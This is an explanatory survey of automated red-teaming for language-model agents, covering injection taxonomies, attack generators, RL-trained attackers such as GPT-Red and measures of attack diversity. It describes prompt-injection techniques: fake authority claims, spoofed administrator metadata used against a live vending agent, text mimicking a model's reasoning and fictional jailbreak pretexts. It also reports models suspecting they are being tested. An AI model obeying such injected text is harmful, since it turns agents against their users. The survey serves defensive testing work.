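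Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the prompts in 12 archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they reran the whole search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. The 0.3% was measured with attacks found against the old model, so it greatly overstated the retrained model's resistance to attackers who adapt.

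*RainbowPlus* (2025) extends the method by keeping every prompt that scores above a threshold, so that a cell can hold several.

### A taxonomy to write from

The researchers had drawn up the list of ten attack styles for their experiment. Damianakis and Psounis derived their six classes of prompt injection more systematically, in a taxonomy they call PIAtlas. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the injected text an attacker could change. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, such as which source to attribute the text to and how much weight to give the reasons for complying. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class of attack.

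| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Adding a step to the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A counterfeit tool result | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to an inspector | Switching to another language | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority | 7 | 32 |
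| Scenario framing | The situation | A fictional world | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |

The 132 sub-techniques are the recognisable forms that the 34 techniques take in real text. The published taxonomy has 131, and AutoPI's copy adds one for meaningless strings. Where two classes seem to fit, the choice depends on which part of the text changes. For example, a claim of authority is social engineering when the attacker makes it in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing when the attacker makes it with a fake system label. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model and the method used to find it.

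Damianakis and Psounis compared the six classes in PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh. They still call the classes a heuristic and set conditions for adding another. One is that the new kind of attack must recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents. This keeps the list stable, but a new kind of attack will get its own class only after several people have used or described it.

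### AutoPI's sweep and refinement

AutoPI tries the 132 sub-techniques one at a time. Its generator, Qwen3.6-35B, receives the sub-technique's definition and usually one example, along with the user's task, the attacker's goal and the text around the insertion point. In the Slack example, that text includes the news article that the injected line will follow. The generator writes one short line that uses the sub-technique to pursue the goal. AutoPI runs the agent with that line in place and, if the attack fails, moves on to the next sub-technique. The order matters because AutoPI normally stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis put the sub-techniques they expected to work best first, starting with most of the structural spoofing sub-techniques, and left obfuscation until near the end.

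If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI refines the failed lines. A judge model reads a shortened transcript of the failed attempt and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as that the agent treated the line as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place. The judge adds a one-sentence explanation but doesn't suggest a remedy. The generator receives this diagnosis and its recent failures, then writes a new version that must use the same sub-technique. On AgentDojo, a program still decides whether each attack succeeded, so a mistaken judge can waste attempts but can't create false successes the way it can in a fuzzer.

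AutoPI starts with AgentDojo's stock note, then tries all 132 sub-techniques and makes up to three more versions of each one that fails, for a maximum of 529 attempts per scenario. A tester can also skip the sub-techniques and use every attempt to rewrite the stock note.

### Breaking more scenarios or finding more techniques

With 529 attempts per AgentDojo scenario on Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting the stock note broke 67.0% of the scenarios, and the successful attacks used 20 of the 34 techniques. The sweep with refinement broke only 42.9%, but its successful attacks used 31 techniques. Almost all the successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the stock note, and all 20 techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt. In the sweep, 24 techniques had appeared by then, and more appeared later.

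Rewriting did well partly because the stock note was written for AgentDojo. IPI Arena consists of the 41 scenarios released from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The unchanged note broke none of them, while rewriting it broke 12 within 529 attempts and the sweep broke 14.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by practising beforehand, and in this comparison its practice included attacking the same target on AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections for each target, without prior training. It doesn't support AgentDojo's office suite.

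| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Scenarios broken, all settings | Scenarios broken, without the office suite | Techniques, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | No | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock note | No | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoDojo | No | – | 62.2% | 21 |

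For the success rates, each attacker had a computation budget, including any training, roughly equal to what AutoPI's sweep used, except AutoDojo, which had about three times that amount. The technique counts for the other attackers come from longer runs.

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. It better estimates how often a determined attacker would succeed, while the sweep is better at finding which techniques still work. Damianakis and Psounis argue that varied attacks also make better training data, but they have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to test this.

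For each scenario that AutoPI had broken, they also took one successful injection and replayed it unchanged against the same model with an added defence. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again, depending on which of three defences was added. AutoPI did not adapt to the defences, so these figures are a lower bound on what it could achieve.

The attackers succeeded too rarely against Claude Haiku 5.5 to be ranked. Out of 97 scenarios, the stock note succeeded in four, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in five each, and AutoPI in six. The paper's summary reports a success rate for AutoPI 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', which is a difference of one or two scenarios. It also reports up to 400% higher coverage of classes, which means five classes instead of one. The budget did not cover tests on stronger models such as Opus 5.5.

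### Searching and scoring with the same list

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas and is also scored on its coverage of PIAtlas, so it could score well just by following the list. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successes from the text alone, without knowing which attacker wrote each text or which sub-technique it was meant to use. Of the labelled successes from the sweep, 73% contained the sub-technique AutoPI had specified, so the labels did not simply repeat AutoPI's instructions. The result also suggests that Rainbow Teaming's practice of filing prompts under the requested style was unreliable.

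Coverage also depends on the number of successes, so the researchers compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead was much smaller in these samples than in the full counts.

The last check did not use the taxonomy. It used language models to convert the attacks into vectors and measured how far apart the vectors were. AutoPI and PIMiner scored about the same with one model, and PIMiner scored higher with another. On the scenarios that the stock note could not break, AutoPI scored higher with both models. AutoPI's advantage over PIMiner therefore holds on the harder scenarios but otherwise depends on the measure of variety.

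These checks can't reveal a technique that PIAtlas lacks, because AutoPI would not try it and the labels could not record it. They can also miss some techniques that PIAtlas lists. Emotional appeals, rewording and splitting the instruction into fragments never worked in the sweep, but at least one other attacker succeeded with each. The sweep may have stopped before it reached a version that worked.

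AutoPI also prompts for one sub-technique at a time. By contrast, when Damianakis and Psounis labelled attack templates from public benchmarks, the median template combined three techniques. Trying every pair of sub-techniques would take 8,646 attempts per scenario, so a tester who wants combinations has to choose which ones to try.

### Generating the whole scenario

AutoPI writes only the injected text and relies on a benchmark for the rest of the case. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write the user's task, the attack, the files and web pages, and the success check. Its targets are personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which store standing instructions, memories and installable skills in files and reload them in later sessions, so malicious text in one file can affect many tasks. Some cases test whether outside content can get such text into a file, and others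 start with the text already there and test whether the agent acts on it.

The generator pairs each of nine risks, such as stolen credentials, with each of twelve attack strategies, for 108 combinations. It writes the task and the attack first, then only the files and pages they require, so testing one email doesn't require building a complete email program. A small server stands in for each web application and records what the agent does there, such as sending a message. In one case, the user asks the agent to compare two vendors' proposals, and the web page with one of the proposals contains an instruction to install a skill that steals login details.

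Without guidance, the generator tended to repeat a few familiar combinations. AutoRedClaw therefore counts the cases collected for each combination and has a model summarise the settings and wordings that keep recurring. It then prompts the generator to cover combinations with few or no cases and to avoid those recurring patterns.

Many generated cases don't work as tests. AutoRedClaw rejects a case if a program can't check for success, if the user's task would never lead the agent to the attack, or if the success condition is already true at the start. For instance, an attack meant to delete a file would always count as successful if the file had never existed. AutoRedClaw then runs the remaining cases on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and keeps those in which the attack works.

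After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of the cases that try to plant malicious text had yielded a working attack, as had 46.1% of those that start with it in place. Each success cost at most $0.10 to generate. Dziemian and colleagues' contest paid about $4.60 in prize money per success, though its targets were different. The first 500 successes included every risk and every strategy. They covered more than 95 of the 108 risk-strategy pairings among cases that start with malicious text in place, and more than 65 among the others.

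Li and colleagues selected 330 cases as a benchmark. In OpenClaw, attempts to plant malicious text succeeded 64.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against either model. Part of this difference comes from selection, because AutoRedClaw kept only cases that had already succeeded against an agent, while AgentDojo did not filter its cases this way. The high rates show that these assistants have serious weaknesses, but they don't measure how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

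### Scenarios that look like tests

Generated scenarios can be artificial because the attack requires something no real attacker could do, or because the target can detect that the situation is staged. Li and colleagues' rules deal mainly with the first problem. Their generator can put malicious text only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a forum comment or an email the attacker sends. The attacker can't know private details of the user's task, and any file or command the attack mentions has to exist.

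Anthropic has worked on the second problem through Petri, an open-source tool launched in October 2025. A tester gives Petri a short brief, and an auditor model simulates users and tools over a multi-turn conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or help with misuse. Many briefs test whether a model misbehaves when given the opportunity, with no outside attacker, but staged attacks raise the same problem of realism.

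Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that give a test away. Some are part of the scenario, such as a model with unusual authority and conflicting goals, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others are mistakes in the staging, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool results. To reduce these mistakes, Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor's work before it reaches the target and sends it back for rewriting if something looks unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the briefs with more concrete background, so that the auditor had to invent less.

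Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the rewritten briefs by 21.7%. Anthropic measured only stated suspicion and has no firm evidence about suspicion the models left unstated.

In the more realistic scenarios, opportunities to misbehave came later and were surrounded by ordinary material. Some models missed them and so appeared to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A tester who makes a scenario subtler therefore needs to check that the target noticed the opportunity before counting its behaviour as safe.

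Anthropic released Petri's third version in May 2026 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. An add-on called Dish replaces much of the simulation with real coding agents. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on tests models inside Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, using each agent's own system prompt and tools. This makes the tests more realistic but gives the tester less control, because the auditor can no longer invent tools to suit a scenario. Replaying production conversations is even more realistic but can't supply a rare situation on demand.

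Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's open-source tools. Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth.

### Synthetic data for training filters

Developers can use generated cases to train filters as well as to test models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, started from written rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model used the rules to generate many harmful and harmless prompts and answers, then varied them through translation and known jailbreak styles. Anthropic used this data to train one classifier that screens users' prompts and another that screens the model's answers. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks.

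In an automated test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Models had written those attempts too, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop attackers who use other methods. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and a few people got through all eight levels.

A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. It was designed to stop attackers who hid a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces or got the model to disguise its answer. It judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the original classifiers judged the input and the output separately. A check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

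### Generators that refuse

AutoPI words its requests to the generator neutrally and retries after a refusal. On IPI Arena, the generator still returned no usable line in 24% of the sweep attempts because it declined some goals. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break received an average of 378 attempts instead of 529, so AutoPI may have failed on some of them because the generator refused, not because the target resisted.

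Refusals can also distort the scoring. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label attacks from AutoPI and competing methods, but safety filters blocked 5.2% of the requests. As a result, they had to leave out 10% of PIMiner's successes against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, which may have lowered the number of techniques they counted for PIMiner.

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to generate cases because it is one of the few available models that combine high capability with weaker safety training. Weaker safety training reduces refusals, but testers have few such models to choose from, and each has its own tendencies. If a generator refuses the most harmful goals most often, the collection will have the fewest cases for those goals, where failures matter most. Testers should record the refused goals as untested and have another model or a person write the missing cases.

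## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Removing a generator's refusals does not make it a good attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models attacking GPT-4.1 on a set of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals disabled succeeded on 14% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size with its safety training intact, succeeded on 16%, and on 72.5% after it was trained by reinforcement learning.

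Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write attacks like those that worked. The trained attacker succeeds more often, but it tends to settle on a few techniques, which is known as mode collapse. For example, Climbing the Hill, the trained attacker in the AutoPI comparison, repeatedly relied on claims of authority.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the attacker receives a goal and a scenario and writes several attacks. The target responds to each attack, and a program or judge model scores the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, and the next round begins, usually with a different goal.

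The training loop needs thousands of scores, so scoring has to be quick and hard to fool. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) argues that agents are suitable targets for this training because a program can check whether the agent used a forbidden tool, such as one that transfers money. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes more judgement.

A program can also reward the wrong thing. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) first trained attackers on one goal at a time. For malware, the program checked only whether the target's answer contained code, because no simple program can tell malware from legitimate software. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which often produced code and so earned the reward.

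### Scoring attacks against their group

Many trained attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each attack's reward with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *η*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attack *i*, *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *η* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, *A*ᵢ, is the advantage. The algorithm makes the wording of an attack more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how much a single update can change the attacker and usually penalises the attacker for drifting far from the original model.

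Suppose an attacker writes eight injections for the Slack example, each meant to get the phishing link to Alice. Each injection gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The counts are invented.

| Technique | Attacks | Successes | Advantages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 4 | 3 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +2 |
| Fake error message | 2 | 1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Another language | 2 | 0 | −1, −1 | −2 |

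Four of the eight attacks succeed, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failure has −1. The formula doesn't account for whether an attack differs from the others, so the third successful claim of authority gets the same advantage as the only successful error message, although the tester learns almost nothing new from the third claim.

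After some updates, the attacker might claim authority in seven attacks out of eight and fake an error message in one. If the two techniques still work 75% and 50% of the time, the group's average reward rises to about 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The error message now has an average advantage of (0.50 − 0.72)/0.45, or about −0.49. It works as often as before, but training now makes it rarer because the rest of the group does better. A technique that disappears from the groups altogether can no longer earn a reward.

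Luck early in training can determine which technique dominates. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, while each failure's is about −0.26. The first technique to work is therefore strongly reinforced, even if others would have worked just as well.

If every attack in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. This is common at the start of training against a strong target. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the problem by giving partial credit. Their judge model rates the target's answer from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the harmful request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), and the reward is *a*(*c* + *d*)/200. An answer that fits the request fully but scores only 2 for harm and 4 for detail gets a reward of 0.3. They also cite RL-Hammer and AutoInject, which train prompt injection attackers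 with GRPO. These two introduced other methods for handling scarce rewards, such as partial rewards from several target models and comparisons between attacks.

### How GPT-Red turns ordinary tasks into attacks

OpenAI has trained attackers on a much larger scale. Training GPT-Red, published in July 2026, took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. They started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

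A run of this size needs many scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues got most of them by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in ordinary skills, such as coding, web research and working with email and calendars. The software runs the defender, the model under attack, until it reaches a suitable point, usually a tool call. It then lets GPT-Red edit one designated part of the content, such as the body of an email, a region of a web page or a local file. GPT-Red also receives a goal, such as making the defender delete a directory or send an API key to an outside server. The defender then continues its task with the edited content.

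Converting tasks in this way makes the attack scenarios more varied as OpenAI's ordinary training becomes more varied. Each scenario also has a legitimate task for the defender to finish, so the defender cannot earn its reward by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious.

In some scenarios, GPT-Red has an image generator and must submit a picture, such as a scanned document or a banner advertisement in a screenshot. If the picture replaces a document that the defender needs, it must preserve the facts required for the user's task. In one case, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee shop receipt with a false web address.

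Before scoring an attack, programs and judge models check that it is valid. They may require it to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay within a length limit, and an invalid attack receives no reward. Jailbreaks must pass two more checks. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation or similar change, since an answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects messages that do not resemble a plausible user conversation.

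GPT-Red can test draft attacks before submitting one. It writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that inserts it into the scenario and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, along with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then revise the file and try again, but only its final submission earns a reward. It can also write programs to generate and compare drafts. In one exercise, GPT-Red wrote a script that ran several versions of an attack five times each and counted the defender's answers. In another, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possibilities.

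### Self-play and the number of defenders

In self-play, GPT-Red is the attacker and trains against a defender. GPT-Red earns rewards for valid attacks that succeed, and the defender earns them for resisting. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the defender learned to resist a technique, then recover as the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later used more complex techniques, such as planting text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own earlier decision.

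Training only the attacker gave worse results. These attackers did well against the defender they trained on but less well against others, and they were more likely to end up relying on only a few techniques.

Self-play alone did not prevent collapse, however. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues countered this by training against many defenders, including models that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. The formula for the advantage suggests why this would help. Against one defender, the same technique can beat the group average every time. If each defender resists something different, no single technique earns a reward against all of them, so the attacker does better by first finding out what the current defender is vulnerable to.

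To check whether the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which is consistent with tailoring. This is weaker evidence that the techniques varied, because attacks that share a technique can also differ in which models they beat. The researchers say that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse even within one scenario, but they base this on reading examples and don't report technique coverage.

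Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, makes a stronger case for self-play. The talk reports that self-play produces more varied attacks than training an attacker alone, and that it reduces harmful outputs by 95% with a 5% increase in refusals. Jaques also argues from game theory that the defender can handle any hostile prompt safely once the two models reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its strategy. OpenAI's experience with single defenders shows that such an equilibrium can be hard to recognize in practice, because an attacker that has collapsed may also stop improving, but only because it has stopped exploring.

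### Contest scenarios and a vending machine

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with people on scenarios from the 2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They removed the human-written attacks, had the models write new ones, and tested those attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and did considerably better with queries. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate and clearly outperformed the contestants, although it had not trained on these scenarios.

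The contest fixed each scenario, goal and insertion point in advance, so the comparison covers only part of a red teamer's work. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

They also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers in Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but had incomplete information about the underlying model and software. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live system by using invented metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

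The attack used an old technique, combining a false claim of authority with structural spoofing. The result shows that an attack GPT-Red developed in simulation can work on a live system, even without a new technique.

A third test measured persistence. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, choosing which scenario to try and carrying lessons from one attempt to the next. Over three runs each, they progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones.

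### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model on attacks and tasks that it had kept out of training.

| Test of indirect injections | How OpenAI built it | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | Ranked GPT-Red's attacks by average success over repeated trials, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half | Resisted more than half in every held-out set, and up to 89% (includes the row below) |
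| Unfamiliar tasks | Kept one dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of agentic coding, out of training | See above |
| Live red teaming | Had GPT-Red attack the model in the contest's scenarios, with the query tool | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks | Reran recorded attacks from the 2025 contest | None succeeded, after a correction for one grading error |

Splitting the attacks by strength makes the first test harder than a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. The test attacks were all more effective than the training attacks, but they came from the same attacker and may well share its techniques. Holding out all of agentic coding shows whether resistance learned on email and web pages carries over to source code and terminals.

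GPT-5.6 also improved on direct injections, resisting 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to follow the order of authority, but not on attacks from strong automated attackers. The two models differ in other ways too, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole gain.

Wallace and colleagues consider robustness far from solved and add several caveats. Some test cases have wrong labels or ambiguous goals, so no model could score 100% on every test. The live exercise left out the protections that surround the model in a product, so it overstates how often real attackers would succeed. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so a comparison with those models does not show the full effect of this kind of training. GPT-Red has been trained less on images, multi-turn conversations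 and jailbreaks.

Another limitation of the under-4% figure is that it measures how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's own attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still adapt each attack to GPT-5.6's responses, which makes this a much better test than replaying old attacks. But the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed that a retrained model can be far weaker against a new search. The closest equivalent here would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI plans to do as part of a continuing cycle.

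Google DeepMind (2025) also described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways to find weaknesses, and credited it with helping to make Gemini 2.5 much more resistant to indirect injections. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's finding that the newer model of that name resisted injections "in most test scenarios", and he rates its resistance as world class. This finding is more reassuring if the attacks in those scenarios were varied.

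### An attacker that writes thrillers

Bullwinkel and colleagues documented collapse in more detail. Their method, AdvGRPO, published in June 2026, uses GRPO to train attackers, first alone and then in alternation with a defender. The attacker trains alone first because an untrained one loses so consistently that the defender learns little. One reward scores the target's answer, and another scores whether the attack is coherent, keeps its goal and follows its instructions.

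In conversations of up to five turns, the attacker built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 90% of the AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1, and on 88% to 93% against three small models it had not been trained against. But nearly all the attacks, whatever the request, used the same pretext of writing a thriller or a crime novel that needed realistic detail.

A common explanation for collapse is that the model's entropy falls too low, meaning that it gives one possible next token a much higher probability than the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of keeping entropy up. One is an entropy bonus adapted from PISmith, a reinforcement learning attacker for testing defences against prompt injection. The bonus rewards higher entropy in the first few tokens of an attack, and is larger when fewer attacks succeed. The other method, OPEFO, rebalances each update so that the changes that raise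 entropy offset those that lower it.

The researchers trained three copies of the Qwen2.5-14B attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then had each copy write eight single-message attacks per request.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overlap in wording | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

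Lower overlap and greater distance mean more variety. OPEFO made almost no difference. With the entropy bonus, the attacker sometimes replaced the thriller with a screenplay, a documentary or a training course, but it still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A larger bonus made its text incoherent. Both methods act on individual tokens, and an attacker can vary its tokens a great deal while using the same technique.

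The defender trained alongside these attackers resisted some attacks better than others. AdvGRPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7% and barely affected the defender's general abilities. On the much older "Do Anything Now" persona jailbreaks, it cut the rate only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while AdvGame, an earlier method that trains both sides with a different algorithm, reached 10.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

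### Measuring the loss of variety during training

In November, Tava (2026) aimed to reproduce the collapse and follow it step by step in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every second update, the defender trained on the attacks that had worked. Tava gave the attacker no list of techniques so that it could choose its own.

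After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Tava converted them into vectors and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. By the end of three separate runs of 24 updates each, this distance was 37% to 39% lower than for the untrained attacker. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

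Some of the loss occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in this kind of measurement. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was between 28% and 32%. This correction is imperfect because nearly all the later attacks in those two runs fell into the longest group, which had no upper length limit.

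Tava also sorted successful attacks by technique, matching each attack to the technique description closest to it in meaning. Averaged across runs, hypothetical and fictional framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, but the runs differed widely. In the final update, this technique accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where three other techniques were also common. The second attacker had lost as much spread as the first but still used several techniques, so distance between texts is a poor substitute for counting techniques.

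In two runs, the variety of attacks rose at first, by 41% after one update and by 66% after two, before it began to fall. A developer who checked only early in training could have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

The experiment shows that collapse can occur while the defender is also learning, but it doesn't show the cause, because Tava ran no version with a fixed defender or a different reward. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are.

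### Supplying variety from outside

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a reward for varying its strategy. They suggest training the attacker with several different sets of instructions and rewarding strategies unlike those in earlier attacks. PIPETTE also uses a novelty reward.

Padmakumar and colleagues had already tried something close to the second idea in April 2026. They wanted one attacker that could pursue any goal described in words, from insults to malware. For each goal, a larger model wrote up to 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request. The researchers combined these into 36,220 training prompts, each specifying a request and a disguise. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using a judge model and a checklist written for each goal.

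The best attacker's success rate on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%. On goals it had not trained on, such as making a model recommend software packages that don't exist, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, but the loss of variety was much smaller than in the Microsoft experiments. The prompts probably explain much of that difference, because an attacker that has to use a different disguise each time is less likely to settle on one. This approach has the same limit as AutoPI's list, because the attacker practises only the disguises that someone has thought to include.

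The researchers also tried rewarding variety directly. They collected attacks from the untrained model and gave the attacker a larger reward the less its new attacks resembled them. With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training prompts, the attacker did slightly worse on the training goals but better on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's.

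Training collapsed with Gemma-3-12B as the target and three passes, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. These settings had worked best without the extra reward. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the failure. They had weighted success and variety equally and lacked the computing power to try other weightings.

The extra reward also measures only how far an attack is from a fixed set of old ones, so an attacker could earn it by finding one unusual attack and repeating it. Preventing this would require comparing each new attack with the attacker's other recent attacks, using a measure that can distinguish a new technique from new wording.

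## Measuring how different the attacks are

Rewarding novelty and claiming that a collection of attacks is varied both depend on a good measure of how attacks differ. Most measures compare texts. Padmakumar and colleagues, for instance, averaged the similarity in meaning between pairs of attacks with the same goal. But a tester usually wants to know whether the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

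For practical purposes, two attacks differ if a defence that stops one would not stop the other. Whether they differ therefore depends on the defence. For example, rewording a request before putting it into code form counted as a new attack against the LlamaGuard-3 classifier but only as a repeat against SAGE. Nobody can run every attack against every possible defence, so testers estimate the differences from the attacks themselves.

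### Four attacks, scored four ways

Word overlap is the share of words, or short sequences of words, that two attacks have in common. A common version is BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. Embedding distance is the distance between the vectors that represent two texts' meanings. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity, which for vectors *x* and *y* is *x*·*y* / (|*x*||*y*|). Technique coverage requires a person or model to label each successful attack by technique.

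The fourth measure, the Vendi score, summarises a whole set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. The tester puts the similarity of every pair of the *n* attacks into an *n* × *n* matrix, with 1 for each attack's similarity to itself, divides the matrix by *n* and finds its eigenvalues *λ*₁ to *λ*ₙ. For a suitable similarity function these are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in an entropy formula:

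Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

A set of identical attacks scores 1, and a set of *n* completely dissimilar attacks scores *n*.

Suppose four attacks on the Slack agent all get the phishing link to Alice.

| Attack | Content | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| A | A claim that the user wants Alice to have the link | Claim of authority |
| B | The same claim in almost entirely different words | Claim of authority |
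| C | A's text after an irrelevant question about gardening | Claim of authority |
| D | A fake error message that reuses most of A's words | Fake error message |

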